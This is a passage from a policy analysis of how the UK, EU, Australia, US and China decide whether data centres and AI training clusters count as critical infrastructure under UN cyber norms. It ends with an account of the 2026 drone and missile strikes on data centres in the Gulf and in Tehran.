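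Ofcom could demand information, inspect the campus, interview staff and enter the premises. If it found a breach, it could order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines while the breach continued. When the government introduced the Bill, the maximum fine for serious breaches was the higher of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover. For the largest technology companies, 4% of turnover would be billions of pounds.

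These duties fall on companies, while norm (g) is addressed to states. The UK would carry out the norm by writing the rules, paying for a regulator and giving operators the help it promised in 2024. The British plans match several elements of the older UN resolution that norm (g) refers to, including emergency warnings, laws and trained staff. British experience also supports the UN experts' caution about how much formal designation achieves. Since 2024 the government has been able to advise data centre operators and help them in an emergency, but it has had no general power to make them meet a minimum standard.

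### Objections to the listing and the Bill

Critics in Parliament have mostly accepted that data centres are critical but objected to how the Bill selects them. One member of the Commons committee said that capacity "is not the same as criticality". She argued that a large facility that serves only as a backup may matter less than a small one on which many services depend. Narayan replied that capacity was a proxy, and that the Bill's separate rules for critical suppliers would partly cover a smaller data centre if it supplied an essential service.

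Baroness Kidron's amendment would have gone further by letting Ofcom bring a data centre of any size into scope if an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or on daily life. In deciding this, Ofcom would have taken particular account of the data centre's customers and its links with essential services. This test is closer to the official definition of CNI than a megawatt threshold is. However, the amendment would only have added data centres, so the 100-megawatt training campus would still have been covered because of its size, even if no essential service depended on it.

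One of the government's own examples supports regulating hospitals' IT systems better than it supports setting thresholds in megawatts. The factsheet describes how two data centres serving an NHS trust failed in the July 2022 heatwave, taking down most clinical IT systems at three hospitals. If the trust owned the data centres and used them only for itself, the new data centre rules would apply only from 10 megawatts, which is a great deal of power for one trust's computers. Patients would still have some protection, because NHS trusts already have duties under the 2018 regulations as healthcare providers.

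The 2024 listing is open to the opposite complaint, that it is too broad, because it covered everything from vast cloud campuses to small server halls, with no lower limit. The government has in effect responded with the thresholds in the Bill. Narayan told the committee that ministers had chosen them to capture the data centres whose disruption could have the greatest impact, while sparing smaller operators. This is a reasonable answer for domestic regulation, but it is less helpful to another state that wants to know what the UK considers critical, because the 2024 announcement still stands and has no threshold.

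The opposition's spokesman said that regulators had barely enforced the existing regulations, and asked how Ofcom would find enough skilled staff when regulators had just told the committee how hard it was to recruit them. The government had meanwhile made Ofcom the only regulator for data centres, after the industry complained about its plan for Ofcom and a minister to share the job. This should make it clearer who is responsible, but Ofcom will still have to recruit the staff.

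A sceptic could also question how much the listing had to do with security. In the same press release, the government welcomed DC01UK's £3.75 billion plan to build Europe's largest data centre in Hertfordshire, although the local council had not yet decided whether to grant planning permission. Kyle called the investment "a vote of confidence" in his plans. The government argued that security and growth go together because companies will invest more readily in a country that protects their buildings. That is plausible, but a proposed data centre's economic value is not evidence that people already depend on it.

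The listing did not grant planning permission. The government made building easier through separate reforms, which Clark and colleagues describe. Councils in England must now give substantial weight to the national need for data centres, and developers can ask for a minister to decide their application instead of the council. As local opposition grew, the government published a voluntary covenant in October 2026. Developers that meet its tests on matters such as environmental standards and local skills can get help with faster grid connections. An economic motive does not make the British listing invalid under the UN guidance, but it makes it easier for an unfriendly government to dismiss the listing as industrial policy.

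AI has entered the debate on the Bill mainly as a source of danger. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Narayan told Parliament that the government was considering how the Bill could better protect essential services against emerging threats, and he warned of cyber attacks that use AI and of AI agents acting beyond their instructions. In the Lords, Baroness Kidron tabled an amendment to find out whether the Bill's category of digital services includes chatbots and large language models. She and Lord Clement-Jones also proposed letting ministers order the shutdown of data centres or widely used AI systems in an emergency that posed a catastrophic risk. The operator of a training campus would have to install any equipment needed to carry out such an order and practise doing so regularly.

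## The EU and Australia: legal tests that look at who uses a data centre

The British Bill would cover a 100-megawatt campus that only trains its owner's models, because of the campus's size. In Germany or Australia, the same campus would probably fall outside the rules for data centres. The EU test is whether a company supplies computing to others, and the Australian test also depends on who those others are. These tests are closer than a megawatt threshold to norm (f), which refers to services to the public, but they make a building's status depend on its owner's contracts, which can change.

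### Companies that supply computing in the EU

The European Union's *NIS 2 Directive* (NIS2) of 2022 sets minimum cyber security rules that member states write into their own laws. Under an earlier directive from 2016, each government identified the operators it considered essential, and the results varied widely. NIS2 replaced most of that discretion with a rule that covers medium-sized and larger companies, broadly those with at least 50 staff, if they do one of the kinds of work the directive lists.

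NIS2's *Annex I sectors of high criticality* lists providers of cloud computing and data centre services under digital infrastructure. Annex I companies that are larger than medium-sized count as "essential entities", according to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)823*. A large cloud company therefore has to manage its security risks and report serious incidents whether its customers are hospitals or games studios. In June 2026 the EU's legal database still listed the December 2022 text of NIS2 as the current version.

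The exception for training clusters is in recital 35. (A recital explains a law and guides its interpretation, but does not create duties.) The recital describes a data centre service much as the British factsheet does, but excludes "in-house corporate data centres" that a company owns and operates "for its own purposes". A laboratory that trains its own models on its own cluster fits this description almost exactly, and the exception has no upper limit on size.

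The exception makes sense for most companies. A hospital's server room, for example, does not need separate data centre rules, because the hospital already has duties under NIS2 as a healthcare provider. But an AI laboratory may not belong to any other listed sector, so the exception could leave its cluster with no cyber security duties under the directive.

Many laboratories would probably come under NIS2 by another route, because the directive also covers research organisations. Recital 36 describes these as including entities that mainly do applied research or experimental development to exploit the results commercially. That could describe a young AI laboratory quite well, though it fits less naturally once a company spends most of its effort selling subscriptions.

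Such a company may instead be a cloud provider. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act*, a regulation proposed in June 2026, takes its definition of cloud computing from NIS2. According to recital 10, this definition includes on-demand access to AI systems that a provider hosts and runs remotely. If national authorities read NIS2 in the same way, a company that sells a chatbot over the internet is a cloud provider. Because NIS2 applies to companies rather than buildings, its security duties would then probably extend to the training cluster, even though the cluster is not a data centre service.

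The exception therefore matters most for a laboratory that does not sell a hosted service in the EU, such as one that trains models there and publishes the weights for download. Moving the cluster into a subsidiary that charges the parent for computing could weaken the laboratory's claim to the exception, because the subsidiary would own the chips but run them for another company's purposes.

### Critical entities under EU law

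The European Union's *CER directive* (2022), short for Critical Entities Resilience, is a companion to NIS2 that aims to keep essential services running through every kind of disruption, including floods and sabotage. Unlike NIS2, it leaves member states to identify critical entities one by one, as EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)829* shows. They had until July 2026 to do so. The directive defines critical infrastructure as the assets, facilities and systems necessary for providing an essential service.

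Customers matter more here than under NIS2. To decide whether a disruption would be serious enough, governments consider how many people rely on a service and how much other sectors depend on it. A government could reasonably identify the operator of a cloud region that runs diagnostic models for a country's hospitals, but it would have a much weaker case for identifying a laboratory whose cluster only trains models.

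A cloud provider identified as a critical entity takes on few new duties. Article 8 exempts critical entities in digital infrastructure from most of the directive's requirements, because NIS2 already covers the physical security of their systems as well as hacking. The provider does, however, automatically become an essential entity under NIS2. Identification could matter more internationally. If a member state wanted to invoke norm (f) after an attack, it could show that it had already formally decided that the provider was critical. Coverage by NIS2 would be weaker evidence, since NIS2 applies to thousands of ordinary companies because of their sector and size.

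### What the Commission proposed in 2026

Recital 37 of the proposed Cloud and AI Development Act states that "Data centres are critical infrastructure for the Union". It makes no exception for in-house data centres and does not distinguish training from inference, so on its face it would include the laboratory's cluster that NIS2 leaves out.

However, the Commission was explaining why Europe should build more data centres, not which ones need protection. The rest of the recital is about investment, jobs and energy, and introduces a plan for "acceleration zones" where developers would get permits and grid connections faster. The Commission wants to triple the EU's data centre capacity in five to seven years. The recital would not change which companies have duties under NIS2 or which ones governments identify under the CER directive. If the regulation passes with this sentence, a member state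 could quote it in a dispute about norm (f), but an opponent could dismiss it as industrial policy, as it could the British listing.

The Commission also speaks highly of frontier AI, describing it in recital 16 as having become "critical strategic assets". It cites economic competition and dependence on foreign technology as reasons, not any essential service that already relies on such models.

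Another part of the proposal does depend on who the customer is. Governments would assess which public-sector activities matter for public order, including those in sectors that NIS2 covers. They would then have to buy cloud services with a matching level of protection against foreign control, on a scale from 1 to 4. The Commission expects most public services not to need the highest levels. Its main concern is that three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market, which leaves users exposed to foreign laws and to decisions abroad that could interrupt their service. If a provider cut off a hospital on its home government's orders, it would do great harm, but the cut-off might not count as a cyber operation under norm (f).

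European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing updated on 18 November, lists the proposal as legislation in progress and reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory.

### Australia's test for a critical data centre

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act originally put duties only on certain companies in electricity, gas, water and ports, according to the Department of Home Affairs' *Exposure draft Security Legislation Amendment (Critical Infrastructure) Bill 2020 explanatory document* (2020). Parliament later extended it to eleven sectors, one of which is "data storage or processing". Belonging to the sector does not make a data centre critical. The test for that is in section 12F of the Federal Register of Legislation's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018* (2018), here as in force on 4 June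 2026, and it has several conditions:

- The owner or operator provides data storage or processing as a commercial service.
- The customer is a federal, state or territory government, a body that one of them established by law, or the operator responsible for another critical asset, such as a bank or hospital.
- The service relates to "business critical data". This includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and information needed to run a critical asset.
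- The provider uses the data centre "wholly or primarily" for such services, and knows that it does.

The Act also excludes assets outside Australia, apart from some satellites and submarine cables. A data centre in Singapore is not critical under Australian law even if every hospital in Sydney relies on it. This exclusion matches the territorial limit in the UN guidance.

The commercial condition seems to be a later addition. An older version of the definition, in a United Nations database of national cyber policies, included any service that let users store data and any data processing service. Under the current wording, a charity that processed hospital data for free would probably not be a provider.

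A provider may not know what its customers store or process, so the Act requires the customer to tell it. *SOCI Act 2018 for data storage and processing*, guidance from Australia's Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre (CISC), confirms that this duty applies to the operators of every class of critical asset. They must take reasonable steps to inform the provider as soon as practicable, and can face a civil penalty if they do not. A data centre may therefore become critical when a customer such as a hospital notifies it.

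In 2024 Australia's Parliament extended critical assets to include computer systems that their operators run for themselves. Under the *Security of Critical Infrastructure and Other Legislation Amendment (Enhanced Response and Prevention)* (Federal Register of Legislation, 2024), a system is part of the asset it supports only if it holds or processes business critical data and there is a material risk that a hazard affecting the system would also affect the asset. If a critical hospital runs a diagnostic model on its own servers, those servers can be part of the critical asset even though the hospital doesn't sell computing to anyone.

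The operator of a critical asset generally has to give the government information about ownership and operations, run a risk management programme and report cyber incidents. In a serious incident, the government can direct the operator to act or ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, to step in. Norm (g) calls for measures of this kind, and the power to step in goes further than the help the UK promised data centres in 2024.

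### A training cluster and a hospital's cloud region

A laboratory's own training cluster fails the first condition of the Australian test because the laboratory is not providing a service to anyone. If the laboratory rents the cluster to another AI company, it becomes a data processing provider, but the cluster still fails the test because the customer is neither a government nor a critical operator. If a state health department pays to use the cluster to train a model on the records of 20,000 patients, the cluster could be critical, provided that such work is its main use, because the Act does not exclude training.

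Whether a cloud region that sells inference to hospitals meets the Act's test depends on which hospitals they are and what data they send. A hospital is critical under the Act only if it has a general intensive care unit, so a private clinic without one would not be a qualifying customer. A public hospital without one still might be, if a state law created the body that runs it. The hospital must also send qualifying data. A model that reads patients' scans could easily involve data on 20,000 people, whereas one that helps managers word job advertisements would not.

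The words "wholly or primarily" are a bigger obstacle. If hospitals and governments account for a tenth of the region's work, and shops and software firms for the rest, the region as a whole is not critical. If the provider runs the hospitals' work on separate machines, those machines could still qualify, because an "asset" can be a single computer or system. But if all customers share the same pool of chips, there may be no separate asset that could qualify.

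A weakness of the Australian test is that a small data centre serving one hospital can be critical, while a huge region serving fifty hospitals and thousands of shops may not be, although its failure would harm far more patients. Parliament presumably wanted to spare providers with only a few important customers. A test based on the number of patients or hospitals affected would have done that without leaving out the largest shared regions.

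The EU avoids this difficulty with the region because NIS2 applies to any large cloud provider. But NIS2 treats a region full of hospital data the same as one full of video games, so NIS2 coverage is little help in judging what the public would lose in an attack.

| What the same chips are doing | Under the EU's NIS2 Directive | Under Australia's data centre test |
|---|---|---|
| Training the owner's models | Not a data centre service, though the owner may have duties for other reasons | Not critical |
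| Training models for other AI companies | In scope | Not critical |
| Training a health department's model on patient records | In scope | Critical, if this is the main use |
| Running models mainly for hospitals with intensive care, on patient data | In scope | Critical, if the provider knows |
| Running models mainly for shops, with some hospitals | In scope | Not critical, apart perhaps from separate machines for the hospitals |

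The EU entries assume a medium-sized or larger provider. The status of the chips changes because neither law protects them for their own sake. Australia's Parliament wanted to protect the hospital and its data, so the data centre gains its status by serving the hospital and loses it when the hospital moves to another provider. In the EU, the important change comes earlier, when an owner that had used its computing only for itself starts selling it to others.

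The provider knows its contracts and can adjust when they change, but a foreign government cannot tell from a satellite image whose data a building holds. A cloud company can also move a customer's work to another building much faster than a state can plan a cyber operation. Australia keeps its register of critical assets secret, and its minister can privately declare an individual asset critical. This secrecy avoids giving attackers a list of targets, but it also means other states can read the Australian test without learning which data centres meet it.

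### AI models in the two laws

Neither law includes AI models among the things it protects. NIS2 mentions AI in recital 51, but as a tool that could help detect and prevent cyber attacks. The Commission's 2026 proposal would make the omission more explicit for cloud services. Under its recital 10, a cloud service includes delivering an AI system to users, but not the system itself or the model underneath it.

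The Australian definitions do not mention AI either, but they are broad enough to include a model. An "asset" can be a computer program or computer data, and a model's weights are data. A model is most likely to qualify as critical through defence. It can be a critical defence industry asset if a company has a contract to supply it to the armed forces and it is or enables a capability that Australia's defence requires. Unlike norm (f), the Act expressly covers assets that a company "will be" supplying as well as those it already supplies. University computers can also be critical if they support research that is vital to defence or national security, so a training cluster with no customers could qualify.

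If an asset fits none of the existing categories, the minister can make rules naming it as critical. The minister must be satisfied that the asset relates to one of the eleven sectors and is critical to Australia's social or economic stability, defence or national security. A model on which much of the economy relied might meet that standard. If it did, stealing the weights would count as an impact on a critical asset, because the Act covers impacts on the confidentiality of computer data. Australia could then treat the theft as an attack on its critical infrastructure under its own law, though not under norm (f).

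## The United States and China: hosts of most frontier AI computing

The British, European and Australian rules cover only a small part of the world's AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, by Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim, reported that in March 2025 the United States hosted about 75% of the computing power in a database of large AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. These shares are old, and they are rough because the database covered only 10% to 20% of the world total and Chinese owners publish little about their machines. In August 2026, CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reported that frontier AI companies and most of their computing resources were still in the United States.

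Neither country's published list of critical sectors names AI or data centres. In the United States, data centres belong to broader sectors, and their operators are mostly free to ignore the government's security advice. Chinese regulators identify individual facilities and systems as critical and impose binding duties on their operators, but do not make their choices public.

### The sixteen American sectors

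American law defines critical infrastructure as systems and assets, "whether physical or virtual", so vital to the country that their incapacity or destruction could have a debilitating impact on national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. The *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (Biden, 2024), known as NSM-22, repeats this definition and names sixteen sectors, from dams to financial services, each with at least one lead federal agency. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is the lead agency for information technology and communications, but the memorandum does not list the kinds of facility that belong to either sector.

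Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral, told a House subcommittee in April that data centres are part of the communications and information technology sectors, along with telecommunications networks and space-based systems. According to New America's *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the US government has mostly treated AI data centres like other data centres and has not developed separate cyber security requirements for them.

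A building is not vital just because it belongs to a particular sector. The information technology sector includes the largest cloud providers, but also small web hosts whose loss would have little effect on the country. A cloud region that processes bank payments and patient records would meet the legal definition fairly easily.

A training cluster could also meet the American definition of critical infrastructure because that definition, unlike norm (f), does not mention services to the public. But the government would have to explain why losing the cluster would be debilitating. As in Britain, its best argument would probably be that the military needs the model.

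Model weights could count as "virtual" assets, but the definition refers to incapacity and destruction, so it covers theft less clearly than the British one does.

The United States also keeps a list of individual organisations. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, is responsible for identifying "Systemically Important Entities", which are organisations whose infrastructure could cause nationally significant and cascading harm if it failed. The list helps the government decide whom to help first. Under NSM-22 the list is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes a particular cloud provider or AI laboratory.

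A 2013 executive order barred an earlier version of this list from including commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services, a rule that would probably have excluded a chat app. NSM-22 does not repeat the exclusion, but Biden also intended the new list to satisfy the 2013 order, so it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies.

The United States has also used the list of sectors in diplomacy. At their June 2021 summit, Biden gave Vladimir Putin a list of the sixteen sectors and told him they should be off limits to attack. Because the list included information technology and communications, Russia could have worked out that it covered large cloud data centres, but would have had more trouble deciding whether it covered a cluster that only trains models.

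### Advice to cloud providers and AI developers

In November 2024 DHS and its AI Safety and Security Board published a framework for using AI in critical infrastructure. The framework assigns different roles to cloud and computing providers, AI developers, and the owners and operators of critical infrastructure, among others (Akin Gump, *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*, 2024).

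DHS recommended that cloud providers vet their suppliers, control access to their systems, physically protect their data centres and watch for suspicious activity. It advised AI developers to design their products securely, test models for dangerous capabilities and support independent assessments of models that pose a higher risk to critical infrastructure. The recommendations were voluntary (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

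The framework did not designate anything as critical infrastructure. DHS put AI developers and infrastructure operators in separate groups, so it seems to have regarded developers mainly as suppliers to critical infrastructure, such as power companies and hospitals, rather than as critical infrastructure. A company can be both a supplier to critical infrastructure and part of it.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had a similar emphasis. It encouraged operators of critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defence, as CyberScoop reported, and proposed a centre for companies and the government to share information about threats to AI. CISA was still discussing plans for it in February 2026. The plan also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres that the armed forces and intelligence agencies would use. These standards would protect AI computing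 directly, but a commercial training campus without military or intelligence customers would have no obvious reason to follow them.

NSM-22 puts few duties on companies. The Congressional Research Service's *The 2024 National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024) describes it as a framework for the roles and responsibilities of federal agencies. Biden wanted those agencies to set minimum security requirements, but they can do so only with powers that Congress has given them. DHS has no general power to set them for private data centres. Owners and operators remain mainly responsible for their own security.

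In return, critical infrastructure operators can get government help, often free of charge. According to CyberScoop, this includes cyber security software, intelligence about current threats and assistance after an incident. Some operators have binding duties for other reasons. For example, a cloud company that wants to sell to federal agencies has to meet their security standards. A 2022 law also provides for compulsory reporting of serious cyber incidents in critical sectors, under rules that CISA writes. The owner of a cluster that trains only its own models does not have to meet the agencies' standards, although the reporting law might still apply.

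### The campaign for a seventeenth sector

In June 2026 President Trump directed national security agencies to protect frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries, according to *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). The United States could cite the order as evidence if it claimed that a particular AI campus was critical infrastructure. But the order did not create a new critical infrastructure sector. CyberScoop still counted sixteen in August, and AI groups were still lobbying for a designation in November.

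The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) recommended making AI data centres the seventeenth sector and setting federal baselines for their cyber and physical security. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Invisible Backbone* (2026) proposed a much wider AI sector that would also include model weights, the software for developing models, specialised chip factories and the platforms that deliver models to users. Its definition expressly includes training, so an AI laboratory's private cluster would belong to the sector even if it had no outside customers.

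Americans for Responsible Innovation based its argument on a four-part framework that CISA developed for judging possible new sectors:

- The sector's assets, systems or networks provide common functions to the economy, government or society.
- Disrupting them would have debilitating effects on security, the economy, or public health or safety.
- Existing rules and institutions do not manage the risks adequately.
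- The sector would benefit from the coordination that comes with designation.

On the second point, the group argues that many industries depend on a few foundation models, so a flaw in one model, or an attack on it, could spread to everything built on it. On the third, it points out that no agency has authority over AI's risks as a whole, and that data poisoning and the theft of model weights have no real equivalent in other sectors.

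CISA had earlier considered adding sectors for space and the bioeconomy, but Biden left both out of NSM-22. Officials explained that space was already part of so many sectors that a separate one made little sense. The same objection seems to apply to AI, since much of the evidence in *The Invisible Backbone* is about AI's spread through finance, energy, defence and government. Americans for Responsible Innovation answers that the agencies responsible for space systems already had jurisdiction over their core functions, while AI has no comparable regulator. That is a reasonable argument for putting someone in charge of overseeing AI, but it is less clear that a chip factory, a chatbot and a hospital's diagnostic software need to be in the same sector.

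Two former DHS officials told CyberScoop they expect the government to cover leading AI companies eventually, but doubted that creating a sector would be simple. Matt Hayden predicted that departments would fight over who would lead it, and recalled how hard it had been to agree on an owner for space. Bob Kolasky warned against simply adding AI to a system whose sectors already work in very different ways.

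*AI Seeks Government-Sanctioned Spying on Dissenters* (Boguslaw, 2026) is mainly concerned with civil liberties. Its sources feared that designation would lead AI companies and federal law enforcement to exchange more information about critics of the industry. The concern has some basis, because NSM-22 provides for sharing intelligence and law enforcement information with infrastructure operators. The memorandum also requires agencies to follow the laws on privacy and civil liberties, but whether that would protect someone who organises a protest outside a data centre depends on how the agencies behave.

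The US government may be able to avoid the argument over a seventeenth sector by adding AI companies individually to existing ones. On 30 June 2026 CISA announced ANCHOR-CI, a system of councils in which government and industry share security information. According to WaterISAC's *CISA Announces New ANCHOR-CI System for Public-Private Infrastructure Security Collaboration* (2026), it replaces a partnership council that DHS disbanded in early 2025. Hayden said that ANCHOR-CI allows the director of CISA to add individual companies to existing sectors. An AI laboratory could therefore join the information technology sector without a new presidential memorandum.

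This would fit with CISA's wider plans. Its acting director, Nick Andersen, has described a shift from broad sectors to the specific assets that adversaries are most likely to attack, according to GovCIO Media's *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*. He called the most important ones the "crown jewels". The shift is sensible for an agency with limited staff, but it could leave foreign governments knowing less than they do now about what the United States considers critical, because the names of the sixteen sectors are public and the United States has good reason to keep a list of its crown jewels secret. Key ANCHOR-CI meetings will also be exempt from public transparency laws, according to CyberScoop.

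### How China identifies critical facilities

China has had detailed rules on "critical information infrastructure" since September 2021, when the State Council's Regulations on the Security Protection of Critical Information Infrastructure took effect. They cover important network facilities and information systems in eight named fields:

- public communications and information services
- energy
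- transport
- water
- finance
- public services
- e-government
- the defence science and technology industry

The list is open, so facilities in other important fields can also qualify. In any field, a facility qualifies only if its destruction, loss of function or data leakage could seriously endanger national security, the economy, people's livelihoods or the public interest.

The authority responsible for each field writes its own rules for identifying critical facilities. The main factors it must consider are how important a facility is to the field's core business, how much harm would follow if the facility failed or leaked data, and how this would affect other fields. The authority files its rules with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. It then applies them and tells the operators and the ministry which systems are critical. If a system changes significantly, the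 operator must report this, and the authority has three months to decide again whether the system is critical.

A cloud region fits most naturally under public communications and information services. If banks and government offices depend on it, it should score highly on the third factor, its effect on other fields. A financial regulator could also identify a bank's own AI system as critical because the system is important to the bank's core business.

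A laboratory's training cluster is harder to classify, since it may provide no communications or information service to anyone while it trains a model. But the open list gives the authorities some freedom to include it, and the Chinese definition does not require a facility to serve the public. The definition also covers data leakage, so if a foreign spy could seriously endanger China's national security by copying a model's weights, the system that stores them could qualify even though the theft would interrupt nothing. The American definition would not clearly cover that case.

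Once an authority identifies infrastructure as critical, its operator must by law set up a dedicated security body, check the backgrounds of that body's head and other key staff, and test its systems and assess their risks at least once a year. It must also report major incidents and threats. It can buy network products or services that might affect national security only if they pass a government review. China's Cybersecurity Law also imposes basic security duties on operators of other networks, so a training cluster would still be regulated even if no authority had identified it as critical.

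Amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect on 1 January 2026 added an article on AI. Under the new Article 20, the state is to support AI research, promote the building of infrastructure such as training data resources and computing power, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision of AI. Like the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, the article is mainly meant to get more computing centres built. It does not make them critical information infrastructure. An AI campus still gains that status only if an authority identifies it under the 2021 rules.

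Other amendments raised the penalties. An operator can now be fined up to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million, if it neglects its duties and critical information infrastructure loses its main functions as a result. This is far below the British maximum, though a Chinese company may worry more about its relations with the authorities than about the fine.

### What a foreign government could learn

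Suppose a foreign government wants to know whether two AI sites in each country are critical infrastructure. One is a cloud region that serves banks and hospitals, and the other is a cluster that trains only its owner's models.

Public information is probably enough for the foreign government to recognise the American cloud region as critical infrastructure. Information technology is a critical sector, a cloud provider plainly belongs to it, and the effects of a long outage are easy to imagine. The status of the American training cluster is more doubtful. Montgomery's description would place the building in an existing sector, while Americans for Responsible Innovation complains that the AI sector has no formal recognition. Both can be true, because the United States can treat the building as part of information technology without having decided whether AI is a critical sector. The foreign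 government would still not know whether the US government considered this cluster vital.

In China it could be less sure even about the cloud region, because a facility there needs an individual decision to count as critical, and the regulations do not require anyone to publish that decision. It might still reasonably guess from the eight fields and the three factors that a region used by many banks was critical.

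| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Published sectors | Sixteen, including information technology and communications | Eight, including public communications and information services, with room for others |
| Decision about a particular site | Usually none in public; CISA has a private list of the most important organisations | The responsible authority decides and tells the operator and the Ministry of Public Security |
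| Does the definition cover stolen data? | Not clearly | Yes, if the leak could cause serious enough harm |
| Security duties for a private AI campus | Mostly voluntary | Binding, and stricter if an authority identifies it as critical |

China has not published a list of its critical information infrastructure operators. It did not name them even in May 2023, when its cyberspace regulator told them to stop buying products from Micron, an American chipmaker. The 2021 regulations forbid probing this infrastructure for weaknesses without permission, but outside security researchers have no official list to check first.

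The 2026 amendments to China's Cybersecurity Law gave the government one less reason to publicly identify a facility as critical information infrastructure. The law's provision for freezing a foreign attacker's assets used to apply to attacks on such infrastructure. It now applies to any foreign activity that endangers China's cyber security and has serious consequences. China could therefore freeze the assets of a foreign hacker who damaged an AI campus without disclosing whether the campus was on its list.

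China's statements at the UN do not make clear whether it considers cloud regions critical infrastructure. In July 2026, it proposed its own version of the norm on critical infrastructure, naming fields that match six of the eight in its 2021 regulations. It did not name the defence industry or public communications and information services, where most cloud regions would belong. China left its list open, so other states should not conclude from the omission that it considers cloud regions acceptable targets.

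Foreign governments can use other sources to learn where much of the computing is. In 2022 China announced eight national computing hubs, including Inner Mongolia and Guizhou, and American companies regularly publicise their largest campuses. Satellite images and electricity connections can reveal others. This information helps them find a site and estimate its size, but does not show its legal status. A government that wanted to respect norm (f) would have to ask the host state or judge the site's status itself. Whether states can be expected to follow a norm on that basis is a separate question.

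## The 2026 strikes on data centres in the Gulf and Tehran

In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Banks and government bodies relied on them, so they were the kind of cloud infrastructure that fits norm (f) most easily. But norm (f) covers only cyber operations, so the legality of these strikes, and of the reported US and Israeli strikes on data centres in Tehran, depends on international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict.

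### The damage in the Gulf

The war began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Iran responded with drones and missiles against Israel and several Gulf states. Lawfare dated the strikes on Amazon's data centres to 2 March, while UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) dated all three to 1 March.

The service notices from AWS (2026) explain most of the difference. Objects struck the first UAE data centre at about 4.30 pm local time on 1 March and started a fire, and the fire brigade cut the power. A second UAE site and one in Bahrain failed the next morning, when it was still 1 March at Amazon's headquarters in Seattle. AWS at first described each failure as a "localized power issue", then confirmed early on 3 March, Gulf time, that drones were responsible. The drones had directly struck both UAE sites, a count the Associated Press repeated in Fortune (2026). In Bahrain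 a drone came down close to the building, and Iran may have been aiming at something else.

AWS divides each cloud region into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power, so that customers can keep operating if one fails. The UAE region had three. Amazon's main storage service kept working after the first zone lost power, because Amazon had designed it to survive the loss of one zone. After the second zone failed, customers had trouble storing and retrieving data, and for a time nobody could start a new server anywhere in the region.

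Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments, and The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) added that government bodies relied on the impaired services. AWS also listed Bedrock, which customers use to run AI models, among the disrupted services. The UAE cloud region therefore sold inference, but it also did a great deal of ordinary computing.

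AWS at first expected to restore the first zone within hours. On 2 March, after the second zone had failed, it estimated that recovery would take at least a day. By the end of April it expected recovery to take several months, and on 15 September it announced that it could not restore data held only in the first UAE zone. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain region was by then effectively offline. Most customers had moved elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy.

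Iran struck again on 1 April, hitting an AWS facility in Bahrain, and the interior ministry confirmed a fire there, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). The next day Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai, but China Daily (2026) reported that the Dubai authorities called this false. After a ceasefire in April and renewed fighting in the summer, Iran announced missile strikes on two Amazon sites in the Bahraini towns of Askar and Zallaq. ICT Business dated the strikes to 18, 21 and 24 July. Satellite images showed damage at both sites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*, which summarises a Bloomberg report.

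### The strikes in Tehran

There is less evidence about Tehran. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, says that US and Israeli forces bombed at least two data centres there on 5 March in response to the Gulf strikes, but it does not identify the sites.

A missile hit a data centre of the state-run Bank Sepah on 11 March, and Georgia Tech describes the strike as "apparently" American or Israeli. The bank reportedly pays the salaries of Iran's armed forces and its Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, according to w.media's *Bank data center targetted in Iran* (2026). Caspian Post's *AI Infrastructure in Tehran Hit by US-Israeli Stikes* reported that a US-Israeli strike also hit a data centre at Sharif University of Technology that supported Iranian AI. Of all these sites, the university's seems closest to a dedicated AI facility, but it is unclear whether it trained models, ran them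 or both.

### Iran's reasons and the question of military use

Iranian state television reported that the Revolutionary Guards carried out the March strikes "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. In July, the Guards called one Bahrain site an "intelligence data centre" that helped the US army, according to NDTV. Iran maintains that it may attack any facility in the region that the US military uses for strikes on Iran. The Iranian news agency Tasnim also published a list of about 30 "enemy technology infrastructure" sites, which SMEX describes.

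Amazon shares a $9 billion Pentagon cloud contract with Google, Microsoft and Oracle, and has long-term contracts with the Israeli military, according to RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*. But there is no public evidence that any armed force used the buildings Iran hit in March.

The main legal analysis of the strikes, Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, gives a reason to doubt that the US military stored its data at the sites. American rules require cloud contractors to keep military data in the United States or on military premises unless an official authorises another location. Just Security considers it more likely that a military would run AI at such a site, because sending data to a distant data centre and back causes delays that matter in combat. Nobody has shown that the US military did this either, and Kahn reported that the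 strikes' effect on US military computing was unknown.

### Why norm (f) does not cover the strikes

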